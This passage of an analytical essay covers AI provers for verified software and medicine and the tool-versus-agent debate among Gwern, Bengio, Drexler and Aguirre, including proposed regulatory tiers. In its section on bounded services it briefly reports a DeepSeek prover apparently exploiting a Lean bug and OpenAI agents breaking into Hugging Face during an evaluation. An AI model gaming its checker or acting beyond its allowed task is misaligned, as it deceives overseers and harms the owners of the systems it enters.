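Verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. People have already written such proofs for large systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on proofs from large Lean projects, identifies the effort of writing proofs as the bottleneck, which an automatic prover would remove.

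In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave general models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The tasks differed between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications and also found Dafny the easiest. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to find more of the steps. These percentages are probably too low for current models, because general models have since solved every PutnamBench problem in Lean.

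As in mathematics, the checker does not check whether the specification captures what people intended. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is very short. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but for a hospital's booking system somebody would have to write down thousands of such requirements, and some, like being pleasant to use, have no exact form.

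Useful specifications are also harder to generate than theorems. Bursuc and colleagues' collection was the largest of its kind, but it was much smaller than the set of about 80 million formal statements used to train AlphaProof. Training on random specifications might still help a model, as training on random triangles helped AlphaGeometry, but few of those specifications would describe software that anyone wants.

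Checked proof has therefore spread to software quite successfully, but the narrow design has not. Bursuc and colleagues tested off-the-shelf general models. *AlgoVeri* found that the strongest models could use the checker's error messages to repair complex proofs, while open models soon stopped improving this way and gained more from many separate attempts.

### Medicine

No formal language captures whether a molecule will make patients healthier, even though a chemist can describe the molecule exactly. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives the example of a network that learns from known chemical structures which ones are likely to be useful drugs. Doctors then test its suggestions in clinical trials and decide whether to use them. The network doesn't need the ability to act, but checking its suggestions requires a trial instead of a proof checker like Lean, and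 a trial takes years and can give the wrong answer.

The learned part of such a system has to be more accurate in medicine than in mathematics. Suppose that one molecule in 1,000 would work as a drug, and a network classifies 99% of molecules correctly. Out of a million molecules, it would pick 990 of the 1,000 good ones, along with 9,990 bad ones, so only 9% of its suggestions would work. A prover with that success rate would be excellent, because Lean can reject the failures in seconds. In medicine, each failure could use up a laboratory test or even a trial. A program can also generate any number of new molecules, but it can't generate the trial results that would make them useful training examples.

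Narrow systems can still do very well in such fields by learning from data that people have collected. Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as the best-known case. It learned from structures that scientists had measured over decades, and few medical questions have a record as large and exact.

### The case for agents

Gwern argues in an essay that agents will replace "Tool AIs" even where those tools work. Gwern uses the term for systems that only compute answers for people to act on, as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

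Part of the argument is economic. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As programs improve, the person causes a larger share of the delay and eventually of the errors. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 they were losing games through mistakes as trivial as a misclick.

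Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient, because a system learns better if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a system has to locate a boundary between 0 and 1, and can check which side of it any point lies on. It needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen points to find the boundary to within 0.001, but only ten if it always checks the midpoint of the remaining interval. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing how long to think, which examples to train on, how to design the network and what to try in the outside world. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

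AlphaProof also learned first from human proofs and then from its own attempts, and reinforcement learning doubled InternGeometry's score. These results support Gwern's view of learning by trial and error. But AlphaGeometry 2, whose language models were trained only on synthetic proofs, did almost as well as InternGeometry, so the advantage of trial and error can be small where good examples are easy to generate.

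Gwern also defines action broadly, including a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on. AlphaProof takes many of these internal actions but almost none outside Lean. The record in mathematics therefore shows that active search helps, but not that a prover benefits from being able to browse the web or spend money. In Adamczewski's tests, even access to a large library of papers made no difference.

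More choice doesn't always help, either. Claude solved more problems inside h1, partly because h1 never let it give up. Gwern argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act, provided it has had enough data to learn when to do so. Current models evidently haven't learned when to stop, so they don't yet meet that condition.

The economic argument applies to provers when problems are translated into formal language. AlphaProof relies on people for this step, which slows it down, and a faster engine can't shorten it. General models don't need people to do the translation. People don't slow down AlphaProof's search, because no one has to approve its tactics.

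*Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. That fits with how leading provers have incorporated general models. But those models brought both broad knowledge and autonomy, and much of their advantage in mathematics seems to come from the knowledge, including how to read English and plan a proof.

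### Choosing experiments by prediction

Bengio and colleagues accept that a scientific system should choose informative data, but argue that it can do this without being a reward-trained agent. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep a set of competing theories, with a probability for each, and use them to calculate which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Test A comes out positive half the time under either theory, so its result teaches nothing. Test B comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

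*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 bit when *p* = 0.5 and 0.47 when *p* = 0.9. Either result of test B leaves one theory at 90%, so the test is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the system should propose it.

There are far too many possible experiments to compare them all this way, so Bengio and colleagues would have the system simulate experiments by choosing a theory and predicting the outcome. One network would learn from the simulations to estimate how informative an experiment is, and another would learn to propose experiments with high estimates. A guardrail would remove the dangerous proposals, and people would carry out the rest.

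The network that proposes experiments has a preference, so by Bengio and colleagues' own chess example it is somewhat goal-directed. But their design gives it no reward from the real world. During training, its score comes from a calculation, and nothing that happens in the laboratory can raise it. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system might still propose "experiments" that tamper with its sources of information, and they suggest excluding these in advance.

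AlphaProof offers some evidence that choosing data doesn't require an agent, because its matchmaker, a scheduling program, used fixed rules to choose the most instructive statements. But AlphaProof then learned from its own successes, and the strong provers outside geometry all seem to have used some reward training. Nobody has yet shown that Bengio and colleagues' method can match these provers.

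Information gain is also a poor measure of a proof's value. If mathematicians are already 99.9% sure of a conjecture, settling it would provide only about 0.01 bits of information on average, even if the proof would transform the field. The plan is much better suited to experimental sciences like medicine, where the main difficulty is deciding which expensive test to run.

### Bounded services

Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI does not have to be a single agent. People want particular things done, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a proof. In Drexler's view, a collection of services, each with a limited task, could eventually do all of them, including developing new services. An open-ended agent that rewrites itself would then add risk but little value.

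A service can have broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is translation, which benefits from knowing a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, yet ends when the text is finished. Services can also contain agents and learn from rewards, as long as their tasks stay bounded. Drexler and Gwern therefore disagree less than they seem to. They mostly differ over whether customers will want to combine all these abilities in one system that pursues long-term goals.

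Results in mathematics fit Drexler's picture fairly well. When AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof worked on the same geometric problem, each system supplied one service and stopped. Even h1, which runs on a general model, is given only one theorem to prove at a time. The success of general models in simple loops weakens the case for small specialised systems, but it doesn't show that mathematics needs agents with open-ended goals.

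Drexler is less convincing about why bounded tasks would keep systems safe. He argues that optimising a system for a task also constrains it, so its components have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But training optimises for the reward, which may differ from the task. DeepSeek's small prover had a very narrow task and apparently learned to exploit a bug in Lean. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a bounded task, a cybersecurity evaluation.

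### Regulating by autonomy, generality and intelligence

If the market favours agents, safer designs may need help from the law. Aguirre proposes measuring and capping the computing power that goes into AI, making developers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm, and regulating systems in tiers. A system's tier would depend on how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence it has to a strong degree.

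| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Above the computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

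(A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.)

On the ratings given earlier, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof would be in tier 1. A prover built from a general model would be in tier 2 or 3, depending on whether its autonomy counts as strong.

Aguirre would treat liability similarly. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Only the ordinary rules, which in the United States usually require proof of fault, would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, use little computing power, or come with a convincing guarantee of safety. This would give companies a financial reason to build something like AlphaProof instead of a general agent.

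The computing rules could produce odd results for narrow provers. Aguirre's method counts the computation behind any AI-generated training data, including the training of the model that produced it. AlphaProof's total would therefore include Gemini's, because Gemini translated its training problems, while AlphaGeometry's would not, because its examples came from a symbolic engine. AlphaProof could still qualify for the exemption for narrow systems, but its computing total would indicate little about how dangerous it is.

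Drexler concedes in his report that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, which is a more basic difficulty for any such scheme. Under Aguirre's tiers, a system counts as autonomous if it could easily be made so, and under the liability rules it counts as passive only if it would remain so after modest changes. Almost any capable general model would fail both tests, so the developers of a prover like h1 would gain nothing from limiting what it can do. It might work better to license the model and its harness together and review them again whenever the harness changes.

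Another objection is that restrictions on agents will not hold. *AGI isn't just a technology* says it is implausible that everyone will stop short of fully agentic AI, citing Gwern's reasons. Aguirre replies that only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce limits through the hardware. Such enforcement is more practical for very large training runs than for harnesses, which anyone with access to a capable model can write.

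*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that promoting tools while restricting agents could backfire. If agents arrive anyway, they will have powerful planning tools to use, so it might be safer to develop agents earlier, while the tools are still weak. It is largely too late for that, because capable general agents already exist. The worry also applies much less to a geometry prover than to a general model that can plan almost anything.

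Aguirre admits that the proposal has drawbacks, including slower progress against disease, but argues that people can still get the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. In mathematics, strict rules for tier 3 would probably have delayed many of this year's famous proofs. Delaying a theorem by a few years harms almost nobody, but many people could die if a treatment took that much longer to find. Medicine is also where narrow systems keep the fewest of the advantages they have in mathematics.
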